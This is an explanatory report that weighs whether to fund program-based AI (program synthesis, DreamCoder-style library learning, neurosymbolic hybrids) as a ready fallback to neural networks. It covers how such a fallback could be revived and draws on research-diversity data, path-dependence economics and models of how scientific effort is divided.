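# Keeping program-based AI ready as a fallback: what the option is worth and how fast it could be revived

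## What a program-based AI paradigm is, and what keeping it ready means

Program-based artificial intelligence (AI) is AI whose knowledge and behavior are encoded mainly in explicit programs, written in a programming language that people can read. Nearly all advanced AI today consists instead of large neural networks, which are mathematical functions with a great many adjustable numbers, called weights. Developers set the weights by training the network on huge amounts of data. A smaller group of researchers has kept building systems that search for programs, store the useful pieces in a library and reuse them on harder problems.

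That work could matter even to someone who expects neural networks to remain dominant. Progress with them might stall, regulators might require a kind of transparency that networks cannot offer, or a crisis might force a change of method at short notice. People would then want an alternative, and its usefulness would depend a good deal on how quickly they could get it working. Few authors have explicitly asked whether to fund such an alternative to keep it ready, although much technical research is relevant to the question.

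### Weights and programs

Knoop and Chollet (2024), in *How to Beat ARC-AGI by Combining Deep Learning and Program Synthesis*, compare the two approaches. (ARC-AGI is a collection of coloured-grid puzzles that Chollet devised in 2019.) A neural network learns by gradient descent, which repeatedly measures the error on known examples and adjusts each weight slightly to reduce it. This requires a dense supply of examples. Program search combines operations from a small language, runs each combination and keeps one that gives the right answers. A handful of examples can be enough, but the number of possible combinations grows rapidly with program length.

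The end products differ too. Chaudhuri's survey *Neurosymbolic Program Synthesis* gives an example from research on laboratory mice. A method called NEAR searched for a program that picks out the moments when two mice are sniffing. The program it found amounts to a short rule that labels a moment a sniff if the mice are close together or if their accelerations differ only a little. A biologist who thinks the program is wrong can point to the faulty clause. A neural network was slightly more accurate, at 0.89 against 0.87, but its rule is spread across its weights.

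A program is readable if a person can follow how it works, and checkable if a machine can verify that it meets a stated property, for instance that a controller never goes above a given speed. A very long program may be checkable even if no person could understand it. Large neural networks are so far neither readable nor checkable. Chaudhuri notes that automatic verification has scaled only to fairly small networks.

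### Searching for a program

Program synthesis is the automatic construction of a program that meets a specification or fits a set of examples. The specification can be a logical statement. Fitzgerald (2020), in *Synthesizing Loop-Free Programs with Rust and Z3*, built a synthesizer and used it to find a program that isolates the rightmost zero in a string of binary digits. It found a solution in under a second and the shortest one, three instructions long, in about a minute. On some harder benchmark problems, it had found nothing when he gave up waiting.

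In other cases the specification is just a few inputs, each with the output it should produce. Either way, the search needs a programming language, and a general-purpose one such as Python allows far too many possible programs. Researchers therefore tend to use a domain-specific language, a small programming language whose building blocks suit one kind of problem. Solar-Lezama's MIT course notes, *Introduction to Program Synthesis* (2018), treat ordinary arithmetic as a very narrow programming language. It can work out the tip on a restaurant bill but cannot find the smallest number in a list. He advises picking a notation that can express what the problem requires and not much more.

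An invented language with four operations on lists of numbers shows how the search goes. *Sort* puts the numbers in order, smallest first. *Reverse* turns the list round, *drop* removes the first number, and *double* multiplies every number by two. A program is a chain of these operations, applied from left to right. Suppose someone wants a program that fits two examples:

- [1, 3, 4] should become [4, 3]
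- [5, 2, 9, 7] should become [9, 7, 5]

The simplest method tries every program of length one, then every program of length two, and so on until something fits both.

| Length | Programs of that length | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | None fits either example |
| 2 | 16 | *drop, reverse* fits the first example but turns the second list into [7, 9, 2] |
| 3 | 64 | *sort, drop, reverse* fits both |

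The right program removes the smallest number and lists the rest from largest to smallest. If the search tries the operations in the order listed above, this program is the thirtieth candidate.

Brute force works here because the answer has only three steps. With four operations, there are 4 × 4 × 4 = 64 programs of length three and 4ⁿ programs of length n, which is about a million at length 10 and about 1.1 trillion at length 20. With forty operations, there are about 10¹⁶ programs of length 10.

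Reversing a list twice gives back the original, so the search can prune *reverse, reverse* and every longer program that would have contained it. *Bottom Up Explicit Search*, a lecture from the same MIT course, describes the general method. When two fragments give the same outputs on the example inputs, the search keeps only one, without checking whether they would agree on other inputs. Each discarded fragment eliminates exponentially many later candidates, but according to the lecture, the method still hardly scales past a handful of terms.

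The table also shows a second difficulty, which more computing power does not solve. Given only the first example, the search would have stopped at *drop, reverse* and returned the wrong program. Solar-Lezama illustrates this with a single pair, 6 and 720. The user may have had the factorial function in mind, but an enormous number of other functions also turn 6 into 720. A narrow language helps. Infinitely many Python programs would fit a single example of an eight-number list and its reverse, but in one small list language of his, that example is enough because the shortest program that fits it happens to be the correct program for reversing any list.

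The same approach works on text. The lecture slides *big ideas program synthesis* use three operations: joining two strings, extracting part of a string, and finding where one string occurs inside another. These are enough for a program that gets the first name from a full name by taking everything up to the first space.

### How a library grows

DreamCoder is the best-known attempt to get round the explosion by letting the language grow as the system solves problems. Ellis, Wong and colleagues (2020) describe the difficulty of the search as roughly breadth raised to the power of depth, where breadth is the number of plausible operations at each step and depth is the length of the program. DreamCoder tries to reduce both in a cycle of three phases, which the researchers named after waking and sleeping.

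In the waking phase the system tries to solve a batch of tasks. For a task x and a current library L, it looks for the program ρ that scores highest on

P(ρ | x, L) ∝ P(x | ρ) × P(ρ | L)

When a task consists of inputs and outputs, the first factor on the right is 1 if the program produces the correct outputs and 0 otherwise. The second factor is larger for programs that are shorter when written with the library's operations. So among the programs that work, the system ranks the shortest one highest.

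In the next step, abstraction, the system learns its library by finding program fragments that recur across solved problems and saving them as new building blocks. A shared fragment may be visible only after the programs are rewritten into equivalent forms. Ellis and colleagues give the example of two solutions in a very basic language, one that doubles each number in a list and one that subtracts one from each. Rewriting both reveals a shared routine that applies some function to every item of a list, which programmers call *map*. There are about 10¹⁴ possible rewritings in that example, and DreamCoder represents them in a data structure with about a million nodes, which takes minutes to compute. It then adds the fragments that most reduce the combined length of the library and all the solutions rewritten to use it.

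In the last phase, dreaming, the system trains a neural network to look at a task and predict which building blocks its solution will use. The researchers typically had only 100 to 200 real tasks, too few to train a network well, so half of the training material comes from problems that the system makes up by assembling random programs from the library. The other half consists of solutions from the waking phase. In the next waking phase, the network ranks the candidates and the search tries the likely ones first.

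Saving a fragment that recurs in solutions can shrink later searches. Suppose the system working in the four-operation language keeps finding solutions that contain *sort, drop, reverse*, and saves that sequence as a fifth operation, *trim*. A new task is to remove the two smallest and two largest numbers and list the rest from largest to smallest. In the original language, the shortest solution has six steps (*sort, drop, drop, reverse, drop, drop*), and there are 5,460 programs of up to six steps. With *trim*, four steps are enough (*trim, trim, drop, drop*). Even with five operations to choose from, there are only 780 programs of up to four steps, a seventh as many.

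However, if a different six-step task has no use for *trim*, adding the operation raises the number of candidates from 5,460 to 19,530. A library full of fragments that seldom recur would therefore slow the search. This is why DreamCoder saves fragments selectively and needs the network to limit how much each addition widens the search.

On real tasks the savings compound, because saved fragments are used to build later ones. Working through 109 list-processing tasks, DreamCoder first built a filter, used that to build a routine for the largest number in a list, and used that to build one for the nth largest. It then sorted lists by taking the largest number, the second largest and so on. The sorting program takes five calls to the library, and the system found it in under ten minutes. Written out in the original primitives, it takes 32 calls, and Ellis and colleagues estimate that a brute-force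 search for it would take more than 10⁷² years. They describe the expanded version as cryptic. It computes the same thing as the short version, which a person can follow, so a program can be checkable without being readable.

In another experiment, the system had to find 60 physical laws and mathematical identities from numerical data. It started with arithmetic and generic list operations, and built up vector algebra before it reached the physics. It later added a general inverse-square pattern to its library, and used it for both Newton's law of gravitation and Coulomb's law of electrostatic force.

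Other groups have taken library learning further. Chaudhuri reports that a successor called Stitch, which searches for shared fragments from the top down, runs several orders of magnitude faster than DreamCoder's method. According to *VeriBase* (2026), a system called LILO combines Stitch with a large language model, which helps write the programs and documents the library as it grows. *VeriBase* extends the idea from program fragments to theorems about how the fragments behave, so that proofs of correctness can also be reused.

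It is less clear that libraries built by language models are reused much. *ReaComp* (Naik, Mathur and colleagues, 2026) cites comparisons that gave systems with and without such libraries the same amount of computation. In those comparisons, most of the libraries' apparent benefit came from extra computation at the time of solving, and there was little sign that the systems consistently reused what they had saved. A large library adds little to a fallback if its contents aren't reused.

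### From pure search to programs that language models write

DreamCoder already contains a small neural network. It is an early example of a neurosymbolic system, which combines neural networks with explicit programs or logic. These systems vary greatly in how much they rely on the network.

Researchers have tried nearly every variety of program-based AI on the ARC-AGI puzzles. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of grids, before and after a transformation, and the solver has to apply the same transformation to a new grid. *Ceci n'est pas une pipe* (Favole, Squillero and colleagues, 2026) traces how the methods changed. From 2020 to 2022 most entries were purely symbolic, and many of them enumerated short programs much as in the example above. People still build purely symbolic systems, including the paper's own, FairlySymbolic. It keeps a population of candidate solutions, alters and recombines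 them, and favours those that come closest to the right grids. Each candidate has a part that divides the grid into objects, a program that manipulates the objects, and a part that draws the result. The three evolve together, so the domain-specific language adapts to each puzzle during the search.

An adaptation of DreamCoder to the same puzzles used small neural networks to guide the search. *Context-Free LLM Approximation for Guiding Program Synthesis* (2024) describes a system in which a large language model proposes answers to a task, a much simpler statistical model is fitted to those proposals, and the simpler model guides an otherwise symbolic search. A program by Dyachenko, which Favole and colleagues also describe, calls a language model once per puzzle to write some starting programs, then evolves them with 8,000 candidates per generation and no further calls. Other entrants call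 the model throughout to revise candidate Python programs or instructions in plain English.

Naik and colleagues used language models a stage earlier still, to write a general solver, a symbolic program that searches for the program each new task needs. They gave coding agents (language models that write and run code on their own) a tool for checking answers and about 100 records of another model's reasoning on each of two benchmarks. Writing one solver for string-rewriting tasks cost a couple of dollars at most. The finished solvers make no calls to a language model, and on the hardest string-rewriting tasks a set of them working together beat repeated sampling from the model whose reasoning the agents had been given.

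What counts as program-based AI is partly a matter of definition. Chaudhuri's survey classifies language-model agents that write code, run it and react to the results as a form of neurosymbolic program synthesis, a category that would include most of today's coding tools. A narrower definition, under which the system's knowledge and behavior must be mainly in its programs, is more useful for a fallback. An agent that relies on a huge neural network at every step does not meet this definition, however much code it writes.

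### Where the network sits

In design-time use, a neural network helps write the program but is absent when the program runs. In run-time use, a network is part of the running system. The two can look alike from outside, but only run-time use leaves the operator dependent on a network to keep the system working.

*Compiled AI* (Trooskens, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) presents a system for office workflows, particularly in health care, in which a language model writes the business logic once, at design time. The code must pass a security analysis, a syntax check, trial runs and a comparison with known correct outputs before it is deployed, and every decision it then makes can be traced to a specific line. *Metadata-Driven AI* (2026) makes a similar case for data analysis. It argues that regulated fields are slow to accept neural black boxes, whereas an analyst can read, test and correct source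 code, so the code serves as its own explanation.

Trooskens and colleagues also show that a program-based system can still depend on a language model. Fixed rules can't handle some steps, such as pulling the right fields out of a badly scanned invoice, so the compiled program calls a language model for those steps while it runs. The code fixes in advance when that call happens and what form the answer must take. The hybrid version of ReaComp restricts the language model less. It tries a symbolic solver first on each task and passes any task the solver fails to a language model.

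A program that uses a neural network at run time can sometimes still be checked. Chaudhuri describes controllers in which a short program tests the situation and then either applies a simple rule or passes control to a network. Such a controller can be verified by assuming that the network might output anything, regardless of what it has learned. If the controller is safe under that assumption, it is safe with the real network. The guarantee covers only the stated property, and how the network chooses its outputs remains opaque.

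A program produced by a system like DreamCoder runs without a neural network, but the system needs its network again for each new task. This can count as design-time use if the fallback only needs a fixed set of programs. But if the fallback has to handle a steady flow of unfamiliar problems, the search for new programs is part of its operation, and so is the network that guides it.

### Fallback, trigger, reserve and revival time

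In this report, a fallback is a program-based way of building AI that people could turn to if neural networks became unavailable, unacceptable or unproductive. A trigger is an event that would make them want the fallback. One possible trigger is a stall, in which more data, computation and research stop producing much better neural systems. Another is a transparency rule, which requires that people be able to read a system, or machines be able to check it, to a degree that neural networks cannot meet. The third is a crisis, such as a serious accident or security failure, that forces a quick change of method.

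The technical papers do not discuss what would trigger a fallback, but the definitions have some implications. A transparency rule that covered only the deployed system would treat a program written by a language model the same as one written by a person, but it would still apply to the network in a run-time hybrid. If progress in neural networks stalled, existing networks would keep working and could still be used to write programs or run as part of hybrids. It would be unclear whether programs could get further than the networks had.

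A crisis that forced people to switch off the large models would also disrupt design-time use. Every program those models had written would keep running, but people could add new ones only with pure symbolic search or with networks small enough for a modest team to train and inspect.

So a reserve has to include people, tools, benchmarks and working systems, not just an archive, and someone has to maintain them so that the paradigm can expand when wanted. The reserve's main purpose is to shorten the revival time, which runs from the decision to switch until the fallback does useful work at the level required. Any months people spend arguing about whether a trigger has really occurred come before the decision, so they add to the total delay. The fallback may not reach the required level until long after its first demonstration. That level depends on the job, and will be very different for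 a hospital's billing office and a laboratory that wants a general-purpose assistant.

The history of programming by example shows why the definition needs this care. Solar-Lezama recounts that work on it began in the 1970s, but AI researchers turned their attention to machine learning. It revived in the mid-1990s and faded again once it was clear that the systems were not good enough to be practical. Microsoft's FlashFill later set off the modern wave. The gaps between these periods don't measure how long a deliberate revival would take, because nobody had decided to switch or was in a hurry.

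Keeping a reserve is also different from betting that the paradigm will win. Knoop and Chollet made that bet in 2024, when they argued that deep learning alone would not reach general intelligence and should be merged with program search, and they backed the view with a million-dollar competition. Their case relied on what language models could not do at the time, and it has held up poorly. Favole and colleagues report that later in the same contest most entrants used neural methods, and that reasoning models such as OpenAI's o3 then produced impressive results on the puzzles.

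Setbacks like these would count heavily against program-based AI if the only reason to fund it were the belief that it will overtake neural networks, but they count less against keeping it as a reserve. A reserve has option value, which is the value of being able to choose later, after learning more. Someone who gives program-based methods a small chance of ever leading the field could therefore still consistently fund one. The case for a reserve would be much weaker given evidence that the triggers are very unlikely, that the fallback could not do the work even with full support, or that people could rebuild it from nothing about as fast as from a reserve.

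## The case for paying to keep the paradigm ready

Some supporters of program-based AI expect it to overtake neural networks, or at least to be half of a hybrid that does. Others expect neither and want to keep it going as insurance. People often make both arguments at once, but the two need different evidence.

### Betting that programs will win

In January 2025, Chollet and Knoop announced Ndea, a company formed to pursue program synthesis. In its launch statement, Ndea argues that deep learning does well on known tasks but fails on open-ended ones, and that incremental improvements will not fix this. The founders think program synthesis matters as much as deep learning, and complain that most leading AI companies treat it as a small component.

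The Decoder's *François Chollet on the end of scaling* describes a design like DreamCoder but far larger. It would draw its library from huge datasets and would still need a neural network for every unfamiliar problem. In April 2026, however, Ndea said it was aiming for "an alternative to Deep Learning itself", using a method it calls symbolic descent. Summify's *François Chollet*, an automatic summary of an interview from March 2026, says this method replaces gradient descent with a search for the shortest symbolic model of the data. If symbolic descent worked, the fallback might not need large networks.

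Ndea's launch statement also compares program synthesis in 2025 to deep learning in about 2012, when a neural network won a major image-recognition contest by a wide margin. Most of the field switched within a few years. But Klinger, Mateos-Garcia and Statholoupoulos recount in *A narrowing of AI research?* (2022) that many of deep learning's main ideas date from the 1950s and 1980s and had to wait for suitable hardware, software and data. Program synthesis has had no comparable public victory, and most entrants in Chollet's own contest turned to neural methods. It may resemble deep learning in 1995 more than in 2012. In that case, it would still make sense to keep a few good groups going, without expecting program synthesis to take over the field soon.

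The founders rate their chance of success as low. Their launch statement calls it "low, but not zero", and Chollet spoke of a "small but real chance" in The Decoder's *Ndea's deep learning-guided program synthesis aims to create AI that learns* (2025). The summary of the 2026 interview puts it at around 10–15%. Y Combinator's *Ndea*, a profile by the start-up investor, lists a team of 15. A bet with a low chance of success can be sensible if the prize is large enough. But the chance that Ndea succeeds is different from the chance that people will someday want a program-based fallback. A transparency rule, for example, might lead them to want one even if neural networks were still better at nearly everything.

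Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and emeritus professor at New York University, has argued for about thirty years that AI needs both neural networks, which learn well, and symbolic systems, which generalize well. In *How o3 and Grok 4 Accidentally Vindicated Neurosymbolic AI*, Marcus (2025) points out that language models now do better when they can write and run Python code, and counts this as a win for the hybrid approach. He called the trend "absolute vindication" in a May 2026 post. He has a point about hybrids, but these systems rely on a huge network at every step, so their success is little help to anyone who might have to work without one.

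Marcus also predicted that the neural approach would reach its limits. In an October 2025 talk recorded in Zuckerman's *Govern or Be Governed* (2025), he said that companies kept repeating the same experiment with more data and more hardware, hoping for a different result. Neural systems have improved a great deal since then, so his prediction is a weak argument for funding. *The Future Is Neuro-Symbolic* (Belle and Marcus, 2026) is more relevant to a reserve because it argues that hybrids are the most promising path, particularly where people need structured knowledge, explanations and trustworthiness.

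### The argument from insurance

Marcus's 2025 essay quotes an argument from the journalist Karen Hao's book *Empire of AI* that doesn't depend on his forecasts being right. Hao writes that whether he is right about neurosymbolic AI is "beside the point". She worries that the research environment for exploring it, or any other alternative to deep learning, has withered. Hannas, Chang and colleagues (2025) come closest to the idea of a fallback in *Chinese Critiques of Large Language Models*. They warn that if the big companies' bets on language models fail, Western developers "may be poorly positioned to rapidly fall back on alternate approaches".

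Put together from these and other sources, the insurance argument runs like this:

1. Nobody knows how far neural methods will go, or whether people will always accept them.
2. Skills and tools decay when nobody uses them, so an alternative that people neglect now may not be there when they want it.
3. Companies invest too little in alternatives, because the benefit is distant and much of it would go to others.
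4. Public or charitable money should therefore make up the difference.

Even a small chance of wanting program-based AI justifies paying to keep it ready, provided that being without it would mean a large loss and that keeping it ready would take little money by comparison.

To show that the future of current AI methods is uncertain, supporters can cite a survey of 475 AI experts that the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence published in March 2025. *François Chollet on why LLMs won't scale to AGI* quotes its finding that 76% of respondents thought scaling up current approaches was unlikely or very unlikely to produce artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people across most kinds of mental work. The survey is now old for this field, and AGI is such a high goal that progress could fall short of it without stalling. NYU's *AI Pioneer Yann LeCun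 Warns the Tech Industry* (2026) reports that LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks, also warned of a "dead end" in January 2026, but he favors architectures that understand the physical world better, not programs. Doubts about language models therefore make many alternatives more likely, and program synthesis is only one of them.

All this evidence concerns a stall. Klinger and colleagues make a more general argument, which they call resilience, that applies to the other triggers. If everyone uses one technology and it turns out to have an unexpected defect, they have nothing to switch to, much as societies that relied on combustion engines had few alternatives ready when the damage from carbon dioxide became clear. They also give two reasons for diversity that don't depend on any trigger. Opaque systems that need a lot of data may serve some users, such as hospitals, badly. And new technologies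 often come from combining old ones, as when AlphaGo, the program that beat a Go champion in 2016, combined neural networks with traditional tree search.

### Evidence that AI research has narrowed

To show that skills are decaying, we need evidence that people have stopped using them. Klinger and colleagues provide some for the years up to 2020. They downloaded 1.84 million papers from the preprint site arXiv, identified those on AI, and matched the papers to their authors' institutions. An algorithm then sorted the words in the abstracts into 750 topics, and the researchers discarded 193 as too generic or too hard to interpret.

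They measured diversity in three ways. Balance is high when papers are spread evenly over the topics. One version of it uses the Herfindahl index, the sum of the squared shares of all topics, which rises as research becomes more concentrated. The Rao-Stirling measure also considers how far apart the topics are:

D = Σ pᵢ pⱼ dᵢⱼ

Here pᵢ and pⱼ are the shares of two topics, and dᵢⱼ is the distance between them, which is large if they rarely appear in the same paper. Weitzman's measure adds up the distances in a family tree of the topics and ignores their shares.

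The difference matters for a reserve because Weitzman's measure shows whether an approach still exists, while the other two are better at showing whether many people work on it. Suppose a field has only two topics, at distance 1. If each has half of the papers, the Rao-Stirling measure is 2 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.5. If one of them shrinks to 1% of the papers, the Rao-Stirling measure falls to about 0.02, while Weitzman's stays the same.

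Topic diversity in AI papers, measured by balance and Rao-Stirling, rose strongly after 2012 and stagnated from 2017. Weitzman's measure generally levelled off too, but at a different time. The broad pattern held with a different definition of AI papers, a different topic algorithm, and a sample with the same number of papers from each year. Topics related to symbolic techniques lost ground relative to computer vision and language.

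This is weaker evidence of decay than the paper's title might suggest. Diversity levelled off and perhaps began to decline, but it did not collapse. Topics also include applications, so a field that used deep learning for everything from medicine to traffic could score as diverse. A topic can also grow while its share falls. If its share halves while the field triples in size, it has 50% more papers than before. The field was growing about that fast, with 60% of the AI papers in the collection dating from after 2018. A reserve needs a certain number of competent people, whatever fraction of the field they make up. Klinger and colleagues suggest studying the "minimum viable threshold" below which a research topic cannot sustain itself, but do not estimate one.

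A newer measurement suggests the convergence has continued. *Large Language Models Have Not Yet Transformed Science* (2026) compares the terms used in papers by Jensen-Shannon distance, which is zero if two papers use the same terms in the same proportions and grows as they have less in common. Topic diversity in physics and mathematics hardly changed after 2022, but computer science papers became more alike. The researchers attribute this to the field's tendency to concentrate on emerging areas, now deep learning and generative AI. The measurement covers all of computer science, so it doesn't show how many people can still build a program synthesizer.

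### How a lead turns into lock-in

Economists who study path dependence, the lasting influence of early events on later choices, have shown that a field can narrow for reasons other than one method being better. In the best-known model, which W. Brian Arthur published in 1989, people arrive one at a time and choose between two technologies. Some naturally prefer one and some the other, but each technology becomes more useful as more people adopt it.

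Applied to AI, the model would work as follows. Let a researcher's natural preference for programs be worth g, let each earlier adopter of a method add r to its usefulness, and let N and P be the numbers who have already chosen networks and programs. The researcher will choose networks anyway once

N − P > g / r

If g is 10 and r is 0.1, everyone chooses networks once they lead by just over 100 adopters. The lead then keeps growing, and so does the subsidy needed to change the next person's mind. Chance can decide which approach gets the lead, since it depends on the order in which people arrive.

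Nuclear reactors, the subject of a 1990 study by Robin Cowan, are a standard historical case. The US Navy wanted compact reactors for submarines and chose a design that uses ordinary water. The Navy's experience gave that design a head start in civilian power stations, although, in Klinger and colleagues' summary of Cowan's argument, other designs were more suitable for them.

AI research meets the main assumption, that returns increase with adoption. Klinger and colleagues cite Sara Hooker's idea of a "hardware lottery", in which a method succeeds partly because suitable hardware happens to exist. Manufacturers developed graphics processors for video games, and these turned out to suit neural networks well, while program search had no similar luck. The success of neural networks attracted money for more data and computing infrastructure, which made them still more attractive.

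Other parts of the model fit AI less well. Arthur's adopters don't look ahead, whereas AI companies spend heavily on guesses about the future. The model doesn't imply that the leading technology is the worse one, and neural networks have earned much of their lead through results. Lock-in in AI isn't necessarily permanent either. Neural networks displaced the symbolic methods that dominated early AI, including the systems of hand-written expert rules that were prominent in the 1980s. But the model does support the claim that the longer people wait to switch, the more hardware, software and training they will have to replace.

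### Why companies would pay too little

A company that kept program-based AI alive would bear all the cost, but if a trigger came, its competitors, their customers and the public would share much of the benefit. Klinger and colleagues review several economic models in which this kind of gap between private and public benefit leads to too little diversity.

Daron Acemoglu's 2011 model best fits the case of a reserve technology. In it, researchers can improve the technology that people use now or an alternative that people may want later. Improving the current one pays immediately. By the time people want the alternative, someone else will probably have built on the researchers' work and will collect the profits. So researchers concentrate on the dominant technology, although society would gain if some of them worked on the alternative. Kevin Bryan and Jorge Lemus (2017) find a similar result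 through a different mechanism, in which firms race toward discoveries that pay soon and neglect those with larger but later benefits.

The data on AI papers are broadly consistent with these models. Klinger and colleagues repeatedly drew samples of 1,000 papers and found that research involving companies was less diverse on every measure. Companies paid less attention to symbolic techniques and more to language, vision and recommendation systems. An analysis of 188 organizations pointed the same way on the balance and Rao-Stirling measures of diversity, but many of the estimates are too imprecise to rule out the possibility of no difference.

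Company research was also influential, with papers that had a company author receiving 26 citations on average, against 14 for other papers. Some of the difference remained after the researchers allowed for topic and year. MIT, Stanford, Carnegie Mellon and Berkeley, which work closely with companies, were among the institutions with the narrowest range of research in the study, along with Google and Microsoft. Smaller universities may have done more to preserve variety.

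Some companies, such as Ndea, do invest in alternatives, and Scientific American reports that IBM backs neurosymbolic techniques as a path to AGI. But their investors are paying for a chance of winning. If it became clear that program-based methods would remain second best, these investors would have every reason to stop, even though keeping the methods in reserve could still be valuable to society.

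### How large a minority should be

Philosophers of science have asked the related question of how a research community should divide its effort when one approach looks better than another. Philip Kitcher's *The Division of Cognitive Labor* (1990) starts from the observation that each extra person working on an approach usually adds less than the one before. The thousandth researcher on the more promising approach may contribute almost nothing, while the tenth on the less promising one still makes a real difference.

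An example with invented numbers shows the effect. Suppose 100 researchers want to solve a problem, and at most one of two approaches can work. The neural approach succeeds with probability 0.8 × n/(n + 10) if n people work on it, and the program approach succeeds with probability 0.1 × m/(m + 5) if m people work on it. Even with unlimited staff, the program approach would have only a 10% chance of success.

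| Researchers on networks | Researchers on programs | Chance that the community succeeds |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0 | 72.7% |
| 93 | 7 | 78.1% |
| 82 | 18 | 79.1% |

The best division puts 18 people on programs, even though that approach will probably fail. Moving them all to networks would raise the chance that networks succeed by only 1.4 percentage points, and the community would lose the 7.8 points they contribute by working on programs.

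Kitcher's more surprising result is that ambition can partly replace subsidies in getting researchers to work on the less likely approach. Suppose the researchers on the successful approach share the credit equally. A few will then prefer the less likely one, because they would share the credit with fewer people if it succeeded. With these numbers, the split settles at 93 on the favorite and 7 on the other, which achieves most of the possible gain without any subsidy. Ndea's founders, who have a team of 15 and say their chance of success is small, behave much as Kitcher would predict.

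Kitcher's model assumes that everyone knows the odds and that both approaches aim at the same prize. In AI, nobody knows the odds, and the rewards differ. Someone who works on neural networks can earn a high salary this year, whereas someone who maintains a fallback may be rewarded only after a crisis, if at all. That would leave a smaller minority working on the fallback than in the model. On the other hand, people can switch approaches, and if they could do so quickly enough after a trigger, there would be less need to have anyone working on the fallback beforehand.

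Kevin Zollman's *The Epistemic Benefit of Transient Diversity* (2010) models a community of scientists who don't yet know which of two methods is better. Each scientist repeatedly chooses a method, sees the results, and hears about the results of some colleagues. If everyone hears everything at once, an early run of bad luck can persuade the whole community to abandon the better method, after which no new evidence corrects the mistake. Communities with fewer connections, or with more stubborn members, learn more slowly but are more likely to settle on the better method. Zollman's example is the theory that bacteria cause stomach ulcers. Scientists largely dropped it after a study in the 1950s failed to find the bacteria, and took it up again only in the 1980s.

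AI research meets one of Zollman's conditions, since results spread within days and nearly everyone watches the same benchmarks. But the methods in his model have fixed merits, whereas AI methods improve with investment, so a few disappointing results from a neglected method are weak evidence of what it could do with full support. Rosenstock, Bruner and O'Connor (2017) found that Zollman's effect largely disappears unless the methods are close in quality and the evidence is scarce. On most tasks, the current gap between neural networks and program search is sizable and well tested. Zollman's model therefore gives some reason not to abandon program search because of one bad decade, but little reason to think that the field has misjudged which method works better today.

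### A government that funds several routes

China is the clearest example of a state deliberately supporting several routes to general AI. Hannas and colleagues at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) collected official plans, scientists' statements and research papers. In May 2023, Beijing's city government issued a plan with four items on large language models and another on "exploring new paths", including brain-inspired AI and robots that learn by acting in the world. In March 2024, a vice president of the Chinese Academy of Sciences said the country must pursue general AI in multiple ways. The following month, Beijing's Haidian district, home to more than 1,300 AI companies, published a three-year plan for AI with a physical body.

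Johnson (2025), in *AGI Has Quietly Become Central to Beijing's AI Strategy*, reports that the Beijing Institute for General Artificial Intelligence was founded in 2020 with backing from the city and the science ministry. Its director, Zhu Songchun, compares progress in language models to climbing Mount Everest when the goal is to reach the moon. In an interview summarized in CSET's *The Race to General Purpose Artificial Intelligence*, he calls for China to explore several paths at once, including models of human cognition and methods that need little data. Caixin's May 2026 commentary, *China's Strategy to Win the AI Race*, describes the country as building an ecosystem for a "post-language-model era".

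These sources are better evidence of what Chinese officials and scientists intend than of how the money is divided. Hannas and colleagues highlight 24 papers as examples of Chinese research on the shortcomings of language models, but several of those are about better ways to prompt or adjust the models. More importantly, China is mostly diversifying into approaches other than program synthesis. Many of its brain-inspired systems are neural networks of another kind, which might help if language models stalled but could also be excluded by a rule that required readable or checkable systems. China's motives are different too. Hannas and colleagues think it wants an advantage over the United States, and probably also AI that the state can control more firmly. China is therefore a precedent for funding several approaches, but not for keeping program synthesis in reserve.

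Hannas and colleagues recommend that the US government support a wider range of approaches to general AI. Klinger and colleagues favour patient investment in "runner-up" techniques, and mention options such as computing resources for academics and benchmarks that show the strengths of other designs. Charities can also fund alternatives, as donors did when they paid for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's search for more transparent foundations for AI.

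Klinger and colleagues also list three obstacles. Politicians, like companies, prefer technologies that pay off soon. Officials know less than researchers about which unfashionable projects are any good, so some of the money will go to bad ones. And public research budgets are small compared with those of the large technology companies. Small budgets are a serious obstacle for a government that wants to redirect the whole field, but less serious for one that wants to maintain a reserve. A reserve only needs to keep enough people and working tools in place for others to build on, which is possible while nearly everyone else works on neural networks.

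## The case for letting it lapse

Keeping program-based AI in reserve is a waste, even if it is cheap, if nobody ever wants it or if it cannot do the work when they do. Few people argue in print for abandoning it, since most people who doubt it work on something else. The case against funding it therefore rests on arguments made for other purposes, mostly to explain why neural networks have won or will keep winning.

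### Planning for more of the same

Google DeepMind, a leading developer of neural networks, bases its published approach to preventing severe harm from AGI on the assumption that the current paradigm will remain the main way of making AI more capable for the foreseeable future (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025, *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*). Shah, Irpan and colleagues define this paradigm as scaling up computation and data, using learning and search to turn these into abilities, and finding algorithms that use them more efficiently. They include agents built from language models and the tools those agents call.

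The assumption would be false if progress stalled before AI could cause severe harm, or if a new paradigm replaced the current one. Shah and colleagues doubt that progress will stall soon because its inputs have grown so steadily. The computation used in the largest training runs rose about fourfold a year from 2010 to 2024, and better algorithms halved the computation a language model needs for a given performance about every eight months. They also cite a study of power, chips, data and processing delays, which found that by 2030 a training run could be 10,000 times as large as that of OpenAI's GPT-4. Their forecast covers only five years, and so far progress has continued as they expected.

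Shah and colleagues' reasons for doubting that a rival will take over are more relevant to a reserve. The current approach has a first-mover advantage in money and skills. Developers have invested heavily in infrastructure for neural networks, which a different method could not use as efficiently. Colleges and companies have trained workers in the current approach, and AI courses on the teaching website Coursera had 6.8 million enrollments in 2023. As long as this approach keeps producing results, investors have little incentive to pay for alternatives that are riskier, take longer and might make their existing equipment worthless. Shah and colleagues also know of no alternative, mature or new, that is close to competitive.

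Shah and colleagues concede that rising costs could weaken this argument. The cost of training a leading model grew about 2.4-fold a year from 2016 to 2024. At that rate, if a model costs $100 million to train, its successor five years later would cost about $8 billion. As the current approach needs more capital, a cheaper one becomes more attractive. They still expect the vast majority of research money to stay where it is. Rising costs don't clearly strengthen the case for a reserve either, because if they drive investors to fund alternatives on their own, there is less need for public money.

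These claims predict what companies will do, but they don't show that society would be wise to do the same. Acemoglu's model predicts the weak incentives, and supporters of a reserve cite them as a reason for subsidy. The first-mover advantage is harder for supporters to answer, because each year of investment raises the standard a fallback would have to meet, and paying a few dozen researchers to keep program synthesis alive doesn't change that.

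The lack of mature rivals to the current paradigm is a stronger argument against betting on program-based AI than against keeping it in reserve. Shah and colleagues also define that paradigm broadly, and one of the alternatives they name is AI that makes minimal use of learning. DreamCoder searches for programs and learns a library, so it has much in common with the paradigm they expect to continue.

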